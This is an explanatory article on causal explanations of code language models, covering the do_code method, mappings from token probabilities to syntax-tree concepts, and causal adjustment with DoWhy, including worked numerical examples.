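# Causal explanations of code language models in terms of programming concepts

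## What is a global causal explanation of a code model?

A code model is a neural language model trained on source code. It predicts a program piece by piece, and developers use tools built on those predictions to complete, repair and translate code. A global causal explanation of a code model is a claim about what makes its predictions better or worse across a corpus of programs. One such claim might be that removing comments from a set of Java methods lowers the probabilities the model gives to operators by a certain amount. Software engineering researchers state these claims in terms of programming concepts, such as loops, operators or return statements. These concepts are human-readable categories of code that come from a language's keywords or grammar.

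### What the model predicts

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method for code is byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. Common strings such as `return` become one token, while rarer names are split into subwords, so `tokenInfo` may become `token` and `Info`. At each position, the code model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

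*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) introduced do_code, the central method in this field. The paper uses two measures of how well a model predicts. One is next-token probability, the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the file. Suppose a Python file contains `for k in items`, and after `for k in` the model gives `range` a probability of 0.6 and `items` 0.1. The next-token probability is 0.1, because the next token in the file is `items`.

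Cross-entropy covers a whole sequence. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, define it for a snippet of N tokens as the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the true tokens:

H = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative log probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the cross-entropy is the average, 2 bits. Lower cross-entropy is better. Palacio and colleagues write the formula as a sum, without dividing by the number of tokens N, which matters when comparing methods of different lengths.

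### From a line of code to a syntax tree

A sequence of tokens does not show how a program hangs together. The grammar of the language does. A context-free grammar has a start symbol, a set of non-terminals (names of constructs), a set of terminals (the text that appears in the program) and production rules that lay down what each non-terminal may expand into. For the Python line `return x + 1`, three simplified rules are enough:

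```
return_statement → "return" expression
expression       → identifier | integer | binary_operator
binary_operator  → expression "+" expression
```

A parser applies the rules to the line and builds a tree, here without the intermediate `expression` steps:

```
return_statement
├── return
└── binary_operator
    ├── identifier   x
    ├── +
    └── integer      1
```

In an abstract syntax tree (AST), a single token can belong to several constructs at once. For example, the token `+` can be part of a binary operator and also of the return statement that contains it. For their Python experiment, Palacio and colleagues took 196 node types from the grammar of tree-sitter, a parser.

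### Global and local, outside and inside

A global explanation is a statement about the corpus, and it can hold on average while failing for many snippets. Palacio and colleagues allow that even if buggy code generally causes poor prediction, not every buggy snippet has to. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the model gave `items` so little probability at a particular point in a file. *CodeQ*, which *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes as a search for the smallest part of the input responsible for a prediction, starts with local explanations.

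Explanation methods also differ in whether they examine the model's internals. Some, including do_code, use only the trained model's output probabilities and compare them across different inputs. Others study its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Both kinds can be called "post hoc", a common label in this literature that means only that the explanation comes after training. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), for instance, presents a global, post hoc method that clusters the activations of tokens to find out which lexical, syntactic and semantic groupings the model has formed.

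Palacio and colleagues worked from outside the network, training models with different numbers of layers and measuring how prediction changed. They concede that finding out which layers matter requires examining the inside of the network.

### Does buggy input make the model predict worse?

There is good evidence that bugs correlate with poor predictions. Ray and colleagues compared lines that developers later fixed with other lines, using 8,296 bug-fix commits from ten Java projects. They used an n-gram model, which predicts each token from a few neighbouring tokens, and added a cache of the current file. Buggy lines had on average 0.80 to 0.84 bits more cross-entropy than the rest, and the gap grew to between 1.67 and 1.80 bits when they kept only fixes that removed at most two lines. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a difference in the same direction for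 large language models. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of bug-prone lines correctly, against 29.85% of normal ones.

Neither comparison shows that bugs lower the accuracy, because the two groups contain different pieces of code, which may differ in many other ways. Palacio and colleagues use this case to motivate their method. They point out that a correlation between buggy input and low accuracy has three possible causal explanations: the bug lowers the accuracy, the low accuracy causes the bug, or a third variable causes both. The second is impossible here, since the bug was in the file before the model ran. The third is a serious possibility, because long methods have more room for bugs and may also be harder to predict.

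In causal inference, the property that researchers change or compare, here buggy against fixed code, is called the treatment, T. The measure it may affect, such as cross-entropy, is the outcome, Y. A variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome is a confounder, Z.

A confounder can make bugs appear to affect a model's loss even when they have no effect. Suppose the loss is 1 bit per token on short methods and 3 bits on long ones, whether or not they contain a bug. If 80% of the buggy methods are long but only 20% of the clean ones are, the loss averages 2.6 bits on the buggy group and 1.4 on the clean group. The difference of 1.2 bits comes entirely from method length.

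Method length is a possible but unproven confounder. On the buggy-code corpus of Palacio and colleagues, the number of subwords in a method correlates strongly with cross-entropy for two of the three models they tabulate (0.87 and 0.88, against 0.36 for the third). If they computed cross-entropy with the formula they print, part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a sum over more tokens is larger. The link between length and bugs is much weaker. Their corpus pairs buggy methods with their corrected versions, and the two sets hardly differ in subword count, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.06 (identical distributions have a distance of zero). Confounding by length is therefore more plausible in studies that compare unrelated snippets than in this one.

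The kind of line could also explain the gap in cross-entropy between buggy lines and other lines. Ray and colleagues noticed that declarations full of new names have high cross-entropy and that the opening lines of `for` statements have low cross-entropy. If bugs are more common in one kind of line than in another, that alone produces a gap. Before using cross-entropy to find bugs, they rescored each line against other lines of the same syntactic type.

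An obvious remedy is to compare each buggy line with its own correction, which Ray and colleagues also did. For fixes that removed up to five lines, the cross-entropy fell by 1.19 to 1.26 bits on average. But a correction changes more than correctness. In the networking project Netty, a developer had called `setSuccess` instead of `trySuccess`, and the fix lowered the line's cross-entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34. The correct call already appeared three times in the same file, while the wrong one had never appeared in a similar context. In another case, a developer had copied a line and forgotten to change a variable name. The faulty line resembled existing code and the correct one was new, so the fix raised the cross-entropy by 5.75 bits. In both cases the n-gram model seems to have responded to repetition, which often accompanies correctness but can also accompany a bug.

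The answer also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on partly written programs with and without a potential bug. On one benchmark, the models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% of problems on the first attempt without the potential bug, and between 0.5% and 3.1% with it. This comparison is close to an experiment, and the effect is very large. Yet the paper found that in 90% of instances the models' common completions were the same with or without the potential bug, which is why the programs failed their tests. A researcher who measures whether programs pass their tests will conclude that bugs matter a great deal, while one who measures predicted probabilities may find almost no effect, as Palacio and colleagues did with do_code.

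### Pearl's ladder of causation

Researchers use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions to identify which claims each of these studies supports.

Association describes patterns in existing data, such as how well the model predicts on methods that happen to be buggy. It is written p(y | t), the distribution of the outcome among cases where the treatment has the value t. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone set the treatment, for example by giving the model only fixed code, keeping everything else about the programs the same, and measuring how the average outcome changes. Pearl writes this as p(y | do(t)). *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding as the case where the two expressions differ. The counterfactual level concerns a single case that has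 already happened. For example, if the model gave a closing bracket in a buggy method a probability of 0.1, would it have given a higher one without the bug?

Estimating the effect of an intervention without running an experiment requires assumptions, which a structural causal model states explicitly. The model is a directed graph with an equation for each variable. For the running question, the graph has an arrow from T to Y because bugs may affect prediction, and arrows from Z to both T and Y because length may affect both. The equation for Y states that its value depends on T, Z and a term U for all unmodelled factors. Setting the treatment T by hand removes the arrow from Z to T, because length no longer affects which code is buggy. An adjustment formula then estimates the result from existing data. Researchers using do_code have to draw the graph themselves from their knowledge of software,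 and a wrong graph can give a wrong effect.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to research on language models in general. Their rule is that evidence from one level does not license a claim on the next. For the kinds of study that researchers run on code models, the rule works out like this:

| Kind of study | What researchers compare | Level it reaches |
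|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and correlations | Predictions on code that already differs, such as bug-prone and normal lines | Association |
| Probes and clusters of activations | Internal values and human labels | Association |
| do_code on existing corpora | Outcomes under two conditions, adjusted for the confounders in an assumed graph | Intervention, if the graph is right |
| Edits to programs or prompts | The same model on an original and an altered input | Intervention, for the edits tried |
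| Ablation and activation patching | The same model with an internal part switched off or overwritten | Intervention, for the inputs tried |

Palacio and colleagues place their work on the first two levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, association and intervention. Their phrase "counterfactual interventions" refers to treatments such as buggy versus fixed code, not to Pearl's third level, counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

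Causal effects are easier to study in a trained code model than in medicine or economics in one respect. A researcher can run the same frozen model on two versions of a method, whereas nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. But removing a bug also changes the method's tokens, as the Netty fix shows, so the researcher still has to argue that the bug, rather than the tokens, caused the difference in the model's output.

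### Where the approach came from

Statistical models of code began with n-gram models, which Hindle and colleagues used to show that software is repetitive and predictable. Neural networks followed, and by the start of 2023 they powered commercial assistants such as GitHub Copilot. Evaluation methods had not kept pace, and researchers mostly scored models by accuracy or by BLEU, which measures the overlap between generated and reference text. Palacio and colleagues objected that these scores do not explain why a model succeeds or fails. They also pointed out that natural language researchers had already found accuracy-based scores to overestimate performance. Earlier researchers had uncovered biases in large code models mainly by collecting counterexamples by hand, which is hard to quantify or repeat. The abstract of a later keynote on do_code, *Towards an Interpretable Science of Deep Learning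 for Software Engineering*, adds that it was unknown whether practitioners trust what the models produce.

do_code proposes phrasing the "why" behind a model's predictions as a causal query in software terms: how do the predictions change when the code is buggy, loses its comments, or is rewritten without changing its function? The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in May 2024 and was a journal-first talk at ICSE 2025, a software-engineering conference. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, a team that includes two of the do_code authors, have since extended the method from code models to software experiments in general.

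Palacio and colleagues write each explanation in a fixed form: the model did worse on a category of code token by a certain amount because the input changed from one condition to another, with an average treatment effect of a stated size. The average treatment effect is the mean change in the outcome when the treatment switches for the whole population. Causal inference provides this effect, but the categories must be defined separately because a code model outputs probabilities for subwords, not for loops or operators.

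## How are token predictions mapped onto programming concepts?

A concept mapping turns a code model's probabilities for subwords into scores for loops, operators or conditionals. Palacio and colleagues write the mapping in do_code as a function:

φ_H : w → h

The sequence of tokens in a snippet is w, and the matching sequence of categories is h. The categories come from a category system H that the researcher chooses. The researcher averages the next-token probabilities of all the tokens in a category, and that average can serve as the outcome Y in a causal analysis.

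Palacio and colleagues originally left the mapping out of do_code's formal steps, but realised during the experiments that they needed it. Their checklist for other researchers now starts with the mapping, because researchers have to name the outcomes in the causal graph, and those outcomes are scores for categories. A list of keywords or a parser is enough to do the mapping, without hand-labelled data.

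### Keywords for Java, grammar for Python

Palacio and colleagues used Oracle's documentation to sort Java's keywords and symbols by function into nine categories: blocks, exceptions, object orientation, tests, declarations, conditionals, loops, operators and datatypes. For example, `=` and `<` are operators, while brackets, parentheses and semicolons count as blocks. All other tokens go into a tenth category, "extra tokens". Each token has one category, regardless of the surrounding code.

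The Python mapping uses the 196 tree-sitter node types, which include both leaves and larger constructs, so a token can belong to several categories at once. The reported results cover eleven types that developers know well, such as `if_statement`, `identifier` and `string`. do_code also uses grammar categories, but to choose which tokens to hide rather than which probabilities to average. It hides the tokens that belong to a node type and measures how well a model restores the program.

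Keyword and grammar-based mappings can classify the same word differently. In Python, `for` can start a loop or appear in a list comprehension such as `[f(x) for x in items]`. A keyword mapping classifies both uses as loops. The grammar has separate node types for them, `for_statement` and `for_in_clause`, and a later method from the same research group classifies the comprehension as functional programming.

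### From subwords to tree nodes

*Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) introduces that method, ASTxplainer, which scores every node of a syntax tree in two steps.

The alignment step gives each node all the tokens between the start and end positions that the parser records for it in the text. In the function header `countCharts(string, character)`, the tokenizer splits `string` into `str` and `ing`, and both go to one `identifier` leaf. The `parameters` node above it receives seven tokens: the two parentheses, the comma and the two tokens from each parameter name.

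The aggregation step combines the probabilities of a node's tokens into one number by taking their mean, median or maximum. For the `parameters` node, the leaves have probabilities of 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the paper gives the node 0.23, which is the mean. However, the paper states that the study used the median, which would be 0.1.

*Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2024) extends the method and renames it ASTrust. ASTrust groups the node types into ten broader categories: decisions, iterations, exceptions, operators, data structures, data types, functional programming, testing, scope and natural language (identifiers, strings and comments). If a snippet contains no loop, ASTrust records a null for loops, because a zero would look like a failure to predict them. For a local explanation,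 it draws the syntax tree of one snippet with a score at each node. For a global explanation, it pools the scores over a corpus and takes bootstrapped medians from 500 resamplings.

Although programmers care about what code does, Palacio and colleagues decided against grounding the scores directly in meaning. They used syntax instead, which a parser can determine. People interpret the meaning of code in widely different ways, and a wrong explanation would undermine a tool meant to build trust.

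The mapping also works with scores other than probabilities. *Protocode* (2025) keeps ASTrust's alignment of tokens and nodes but applies it to confidence scores from a different attribution method, and groups the results into eight categories.

The ASTxplainer and ASTrust papers both scored twelve open models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on Python code from 2022, which is newer than the models' training data. They describe their test sets differently but print identical category scores, so they amount to one measurement. The overall score ranges from 0.48 for GPT-Neo 125M, which learned mostly from natural language, to 0.84 for the two-billion-parameter CodeGen model fine-tuned on Python. Models with similar benchmark scores can have very different category scores. On CodeBLEU, a measure of overlap with reference code that also takes syntax into account, a small model called CodeParrot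 scores slightly higher than this CodeGen model (0.194 against 0.181). But CodeParrot scores only 0.47 on data types, where CodeGen scores 0.83.

### One line scored two ways

Take the Python line `if x > 0: return x`, and suppose a model gives its tokens these next-token probabilities:

| `if` | `x` | `>` | `0` | `:` | `return` | `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

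do_code's keyword categories are for Java, but the same idea carries over. The only conditional keyword is `if`, so conditionals score 0.90. The operator `>` scores 0.60. The two `x` tokens and the `0` fall into the remainder, with a mean of 0.57.

A grammar mapping scores the nodes of the tree, which here leaves out the `block` node that tree-sitter places around the return statement:

```
if_statement                0.70
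├── if                      0.90
├── comparison_operator     0.50
│   ├── identifier   x      0.40
│   ├── >                   0.60
│   └── integer      0      0.50
├── :                       0.98
└── return_statement        0.75
    ├── return              0.70
    └── identifier   x      0.80
```

All seven tokens belong to the if-statement and have an average probability of 0.70, while the three in the comparison average 0.50. From the same seven probabilities, one researcher would report that the model predicts conditionals very well, and another that it predicts the condition itself poorly. Palacio and colleagues treat 0.6 as the lowest acceptable score in ASTxplainer. By that standard, the conditional passes under both mappings, but the comparison fails, and a keyword mapping does not score it.

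The choice matters even more once a researcher intervenes. Suppose a change to the code before this line lowers the probability of the first `x` from 0.40 to 0.10 and leaves the others alone:

| Category | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional keywords | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Remainder | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Comparison | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
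| Whole if-statement | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the categories are keywords, the change shows no effect on conditionals. When they are grammar nodes and the scores are averaged with means, it harms both the comparison and the if-statement. With medians, it shows no effect on any category, although the model has become four times less likely to predict the right variable. All three results are calculated correctly, but they differ because the size of the effect on conditionals depends on which categories and which averaging method the researcher chooses.

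### Overlaps, punctuation and names

Subword tokens do not always match grammatical boundaries. ASTrust's definition allows several tokens to share a leaf but rules out a token that covers several leaves. When Palacio and colleagues built do_code, they found that byte pair encoding sometimes splits a keyword across tokens and sometimes merges several keywords into one token. For example, a tokenizer might merge `):` into a single token. In `def f(x):`, the parenthesis belongs to the parameter list and the colon to the function definition. The model assigns the merged token one probability, and the alignment rule does not specify how to divide it between the two nodes.

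For the Java experiments, Palacio and colleagues reduced the problem by training their own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 10,000, so that they could reserve tokens for particular categories. Researchers can't do this when they want to explain a model that someone else has trained. For these cases, Palacio and colleagues wrote functions to align the tokens with the categories. They leave open whether each token should belong to only one category or may belong to several.

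Nesting also creates overlaps. In the example, the first `x` counts towards the identifier, the comparison and the if-statement, and in a real file it would also count towards the function and everything else around it. The average sample in the ASTrust study has 104 tokens but 166 nodes, in a tree 30 levels high. When one `for` loop is inside another, the tokens of the inner loop count towards `for_statement` twice. The scores of different constructs are therefore not independent, and a drop in the score for if-statements may come from anything the statements contain.

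Punctuation is frequent and often easy to predict. In the example, the colon is nearly certain, and without it the if-statement would score 0.65 instead of 0.70. In all four of do_code's Java datasets, blocks are the most frequent category and tests the least frequent, so the score for blocks is computed from far more tokens. Category names can also be misleading. ASTrust's "scope" category includes closing brackets, although a programmer would take the word to mean where in a program a variable is visible. The best model's highest score, 0.94, is for this category.

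Names cause the opposite problem, because they are hard to predict and occur inside almost every construct. A variable name to which the model assigns a low probability lowers the scores of the comparison, return statement or if-statement that contain it. GPT-Neo 125M scored only 0.32 on ASTrust's natural language category, which includes identifiers, and some of its low scores on other constructs may come from the names inside them. A keyword mapping avoids this by leaving names out, but it also leaves out most of what a programmer writes in a condition.

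### Do the scores help programmers?

Palacio and colleagues tested ASTrust's displays in a survey. They contacted 50 people, of whom 27 completed the survey, and excluded three for low-quality answers, which left 24. Each survey showed a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model's completions of four incomplete Python methods. A control group saw only the code. The other groups saw the token probabilities in a row, a partial tree that covered only the generated code, or a complete tree that included the prompt.

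| Answer | Token sequence | Partial tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display useful for explaining the model | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| Display easy to read and use | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| Display unnecessarily complex | 42% | 14% | 67% |
| Model not reliable | 42% | 57% | 67% |
| Model highly reliable | 29% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier ASTxplainer paper reports 40 survey responses, but its percentages match these apart from rounding. The two papers therefore appear to describe the same survey and should not count as two pieces of evidence.

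The groups were tiny, apparently seven, seven and six people, since the percentages are sevenths in the first two columns and sixths in the third. If so, the plain sequence beat the complete tree on usefulness by four people out of seven to three out of six, and one changed answer would have reversed the order. Palacio and colleagues conclude that participants viewed the tree displays most favourably. The partial tree was clearly the easiest to read, but the plain sequence scored highest on usefulness, and 75% of the people who saw it found its information at least slightly useful, against about 67% for the trees.

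They also conclude that the trees worked best for judging whether the model was reliable, since nobody who saw a tree called the model highly reliable. But all four examples contained an error, so a display that made people suspicious of every completion would have done just as well. Researchers could distinguish these effects only with a study that included correct code.

The written answers are more encouraging. One example used `=` where Python requires `==`. Participants who saw no probabilities tended to speculate about gaps in the model's training, while one who saw them pointed to the `=`, which had a probability of 0.0096. But this benefit comes from a single token's probability, which the plain sequence also shows. Participants disliked seeing whitespace and punctuation in the displays, and those who saw the complete tree complained of too much information.

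### What a high score shows

Palacio and colleagues argue in the do_code paper that if a model predicts what a programmer would expect at some point in a function declaration, this suggests it has statistically learned "some understanding" of the concept, though how much understanding this shows depends on what the score measures.

ASTrust assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Palacio and colleagues cite earlier work that found code models fairly well calibrated for code completion. But calibration concerns individual tokens, and the score's meaning also depends on the task. On existing code, it measures how well the model predicted what a developer wrote. On code the model has just generated, it measures how confident the model was in its own choice, which can be high even when that choice introduces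 a bug.

A low score does not always mean a wrong prediction. The do_code paper counts a category as an error when its average probability is below 0.5. In the worked example, the first `x` has a probability of 0.40, but it is still the model's first choice if the other 0.60 is spread thinly over many tokens. A token's position also affects its score. Palacio and colleagues suggest that data types score poorly in Python partly because they are rare and tend to come early in a snippet, when the model has seen little context. A programmer might wrongly conclude from the low score that the model has trouble with types as such.

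The loop scores from the twelve-model study are the clearest reason for caution. The two-billion-parameter CodeGen model has three versions. The first was trained mostly on natural language, the second was the first trained further on several programming languages, and the third was the second trained further on Python.

| CodeGen 2B, latest training data | Overall score | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
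| Natural language | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Several programming languages | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Python | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Training on code raised the overall score by 0.19 but barely changed the score for loops. GPT-Neo 125M, the weakest model overall, still reached 0.74 on loops. Palacio and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because `for` and `while` also occur in English with similar meanings. If they are right, much of the loop score reflects familiarity with common words. The Python model scored slightly lower on loops than its predecessor, which had seen far less code, but this probably doesn't mean that it understands loops less well.

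A model could score highly on Python's loops by learning only their form. Suppose a loop has 20 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 19 of them but only 0.1 to the one that sets the number of repetitions. The mean is 0.86 and the median 0.9, although the model has failed on the token that decides whether the program works. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) traces predictions back to parts of the input. The model it examined relied far more on general syntax than on loops and conditionals, which is some evidence that models do rely on form. To find out whether a model has learned what a loop does, a researcher has to change the loop's behavior, for instance by changing its bound, and check whether the predictions that depend on it change accordingly.

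## How is a causal effect computed from code data?

A concept mapping produces scores for loops, operators and other concepts. The do_code method then estimates in four steps how much a treatment, such as fixing a bug, changes those scores. The researcher draws a causal graph, uses it to derive the quantity to estimate, estimates that quantity from data, and tries to refute the result.

Palacio and colleagues modelled these steps on DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal analysis in any field. As Sharma and Kiciman explain in *DoWhy* (2020), most other libraries cover only the estimation step and leave users to work out the assumptions and the checks on their own. DoWhy does the calculations for all four steps, but the researcher still makes the choices that give the result its meaning:

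| Step | The researcher supplies | DoWhy computes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A table of data and a graph of which variables cause which | A formal version of the graph |
| Identify | The effect of interest, such as that of T on Y | The formulas that would recover this effect from data, if the graph is right |
| Estimate | A choice of formula and statistical method | The size of the effect, with a confidence interval and a significance test |
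| Refute | A choice of tests, and a judgement of how much change is too much | New estimates from altered data |

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, whose CausalSE extends do_code to other software experiments, distinguish three easily confused terms. The estimand is the quantity the researcher wants to know, the estimator is the statistical method, and the estimate is the number that method produces.

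### Drawing the graph

Palacio and colleagues drew seven graphs with the usual arrows, from T to Y and from Z to both:

| Treatment | What they compared | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Buggy and fixed methods | 64,722 Java methods |
| Comments | Methods with and without comments | 6,664 Java methods |
| Small syntactic differences | Pairs of Type II clones | 666 Java methods |
| Larger syntactic differences | Pairs of Type III clones | 8,097 Java methods |
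| Number of layers | Smaller and larger networks | Java methods from CodeSearchNet |
| Number of units per layer | Narrower and wider networks | Java methods from CodeSearchNet |
| Hidden syntax | Hiding the tokens of one AST node type, or as many random tokens | 8,299 Python methods |

Clones are pieces of code that do the same job. Type II clones differ only in details such as names, literals, types, layout and comments, while Type III clones can also differ in some statements. Neither clone in a pair is the original, so there are no treated and control groups. Palacio and colleagues instead used a numerical treatment, the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of edits needed to turn one method into the other. The outcome was the difference between the model's cross-entropies on the two methods.

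For the other treatments, the outcomes were cross-entropy, the average next-token probability for each concept, and AST similarity. AST similarity, used for the model that fills in hidden tokens, compares the syntax tree of the restored program with that of the original on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

They calculated AST similarity with a normalised Levenshtein distance, the Jaccard index and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. Suppose the original program has the node types `if_statement`, `comparison_operator`, `identifier` and `integer`, and the restored program has `call` in place of `comparison_operator`. The two sets share three of their five distinct types, so the Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6. The Sørensen–Dice coefficient is twice the number of shared types divided by the sum of the two set sizes, which gives 6/8, or 0.75.

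For the confounders, Palacio and colleagues started from standard code metrics:

- size and complexity: lines of code, McCabe's complexity (the number of independent paths through a method) and the deepest level of nested blocks;
- counts of constructs: returns, loops, comparisons, try/catch blocks, parenthesised expressions, lambda expressions, anonymous classes and inner classes;
- counts of smaller elements: variables, string literals, modifiers, log statements and unique words.

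They also used the number of subwords in a method.

Palacio and colleagues looked for confounders by checking how each metric correlated with the treatment and with the outcome. The metrics often correlated strongly with the outcome but always weakly with the treatment, so there is little sign that they are confounders. In the comments data, for instance, the number of unique words correlated with cross-entropy, the outcome, at 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. For the treatment, the small gap in subword count between buggy and fixed methods also appeared in the other three Java datasets, with Jensen-Shannon distances of 0.04 to 0.07, and the other metrics showed similarly small gaps.

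It is hard to see how code metrics could confound the effect of the number of layers. Researchers choose the number of layers before testing the model, so the length of the test methods cannot influence that choice. The causal graph can therefore reasonably include an arrow from method length to cross-entropy, but not one from method length to the number of layers.

### From the graph to a formula

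In the second step, DoWhy searches the graph for a way to separate the effect of T from the influence of Z. The most common way is the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a route from T to Y that starts with an arrow into T, such as T ← Z → Y. A set of variables meets the criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that T causes. The researcher can then compare cases with equal values of those variables.

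DoWhy also supports instrumental variables, mediation analysis, and the front-door criterion, which uses a variable that carries the effect from T to Y. The do_code study uses only the back-door criterion and instrumental variables.

The formula for the observed outcome and the one for the outcome under an intervention are nearly the same:

p(Y | T = t) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) · p(z | t)

p(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) · p(z)

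Both formulas take the outcome at each value z of the confounder and average over those values, differing only in the weights. The first uses p(z | t), the frequency of each value within one treatment group. The second, known as the adjustment formula, uses p(z), the frequency of each value in the whole population. The weights become p(z) because an intervention removes the arrow from Z to T.

The earlier example of long and short methods shows what this does, here with 100 buggy and 100 fixed methods:

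| | Buggy methods | Fixed methods | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, cross-entropy 3 | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Short, cross-entropy 1 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Raw mean | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Adjusted mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | |

The raw means use each group's own mix of lengths:

buggy: 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6

fixed: 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4

The adjusted means use the mix in the whole population, where half of the methods are long:

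buggy: 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.0

fixed: 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.0

The gap of 1.2 disappears, and the estimated effect of bugs is zero. Adjustment does not remove a real effect, though. If each bug added 0.5 to the cross-entropy, the raw means would be 3.1 and 1.4, a gap of 1.7. The adjusted means would be 2.5 and 2.0, which gives the correct effect of 0.5.

When both groups have the same mix of lengths, p(z | t) equals p(z) and the two formulas give the same result. The do_code datasets nearly meet this condition for subword count, so adjusting for it should barely change the raw difference in means.

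### What the formula assumes

The adjustment formula is valid only if, among cases with equal confounder values, the treatment is unrelated to how the cases would have turned out. This assumption is called ignorability. Let Y¹ be the outcome a snippet would have under treatment 1, and Y⁰ its outcome under treatment 0. The standard form is:

(Y⁰, Y¹) ⊥ T | Z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In the example, among methods of equal length, whether a method is buggy must be unrelated to how hard it would be to predict if all of them were fixed. An unmeasured confounder violates this assumption. If less experienced developers write more bugs and also choose stranger names, buggy methods will be harder to predict than fixed ones of the same length, even if the bugs themselves don't make prediction harder.

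Palacio and colleagues describe the assumption correctly in words, but their formula is Y ⊥ Z | T, which means that length and cross-entropy are independent among buggy methods. This is false in the example, where length completely determines cross-entropy. If it were true, length could not be a confounder.

The data must also contain both treatments at each value of the confounder. If all the buggy methods were long and all the fixed ones short, the formula would require the cross-entropy of short buggy methods, but the data would contain none. A statistical model could estimate that value only by extrapolating from the long buggy methods.

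The result also depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose the 200 methods are 100 buggy methods and their corrected versions, and the corrected versions are shorter because fixing the bugs removed code. Length is now a mediator, a variable through which the treatment has its effect. The total effect of fixing the bugs is the raw difference, −1.2, and adjusting for length wrongly reduces it to zero. The table is the same as before, so the researcher cannot tell from it alone whether to adjust for length.

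*DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this mistake with simulated data. The treatment raised the outcome by about 10, entirely through a mediator. Adjusting for the mediator as if it were a confounder gave an estimated effect of zero with a narrow confidence interval, and nothing in the data revealed the error. Wrongly adjusting for an instrument made the estimates vary widely from sample to sample, which an analyst could notice but might blame on the statistical method or too little data.

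The same mistake is easy to make with code. Deleting comments also deletes their subwords, so the subword count is partly a result of the treatment. Adjusting for that count may remove some of the effect under study. DoWhy does not prevent this mistake if the researcher draws only part of the graph, because it treats the remaining variables as potential confounders.

Identification establishes only that the effect can be calculated if the graph is right. It doesn't test the graph, although Palacio and colleagues count it as a test and report that all their graphs passed. Data can contradict some graphs, because a missing arrow implies that two variables are independent under certain conditions. But the basic graph of T, Y and Z has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence, and no dataset of the three variables could contradict it. Researchers have to justify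 such a graph from what they know about software.

### Estimating the effect

In the third step, the researcher applies the formula to the data. The usual estimand is the average treatment effect (ATE):

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

E is the average over the population of code snippets. Palacio and colleagues assign 0 to buggy methods and 1 to fixed ones, so a negative ATE on cross-entropy or a positive ATE on next-token probability means that fixing bugs improves the model's predictions. The ATE is in the same units as the outcome, so an ATE of 0.02 on the loop score means that the average probability rose by 0.02.

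Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a treatment raised the cross-entropy of long methods by 1 and lowered that of short ones by 1, and there were equally many of each, the ATE would be zero. Researchers can check for this by computing the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect within a subgroup such as long methods.

With one confounder that has two values, a researcher can do the adjustment by hand. With more than a dozen metrics, hardly any two methods agree on all of them. For treatments with two values, such as buggy and fixed, do_code uses propensity scores to get around this. A method's propensity score is the probability that it is in the treated group, given its confounders:

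e(z) = P(T = 1 | Z = z)

Researchers usually estimate the score with a logistic regression. In the example, 20 of the 100 long methods are fixed, so a long method has a score of 0.2. A short method has a score of 0.8. If adjusting for all the confounders removes the bias, adjusting for the score alone does too.

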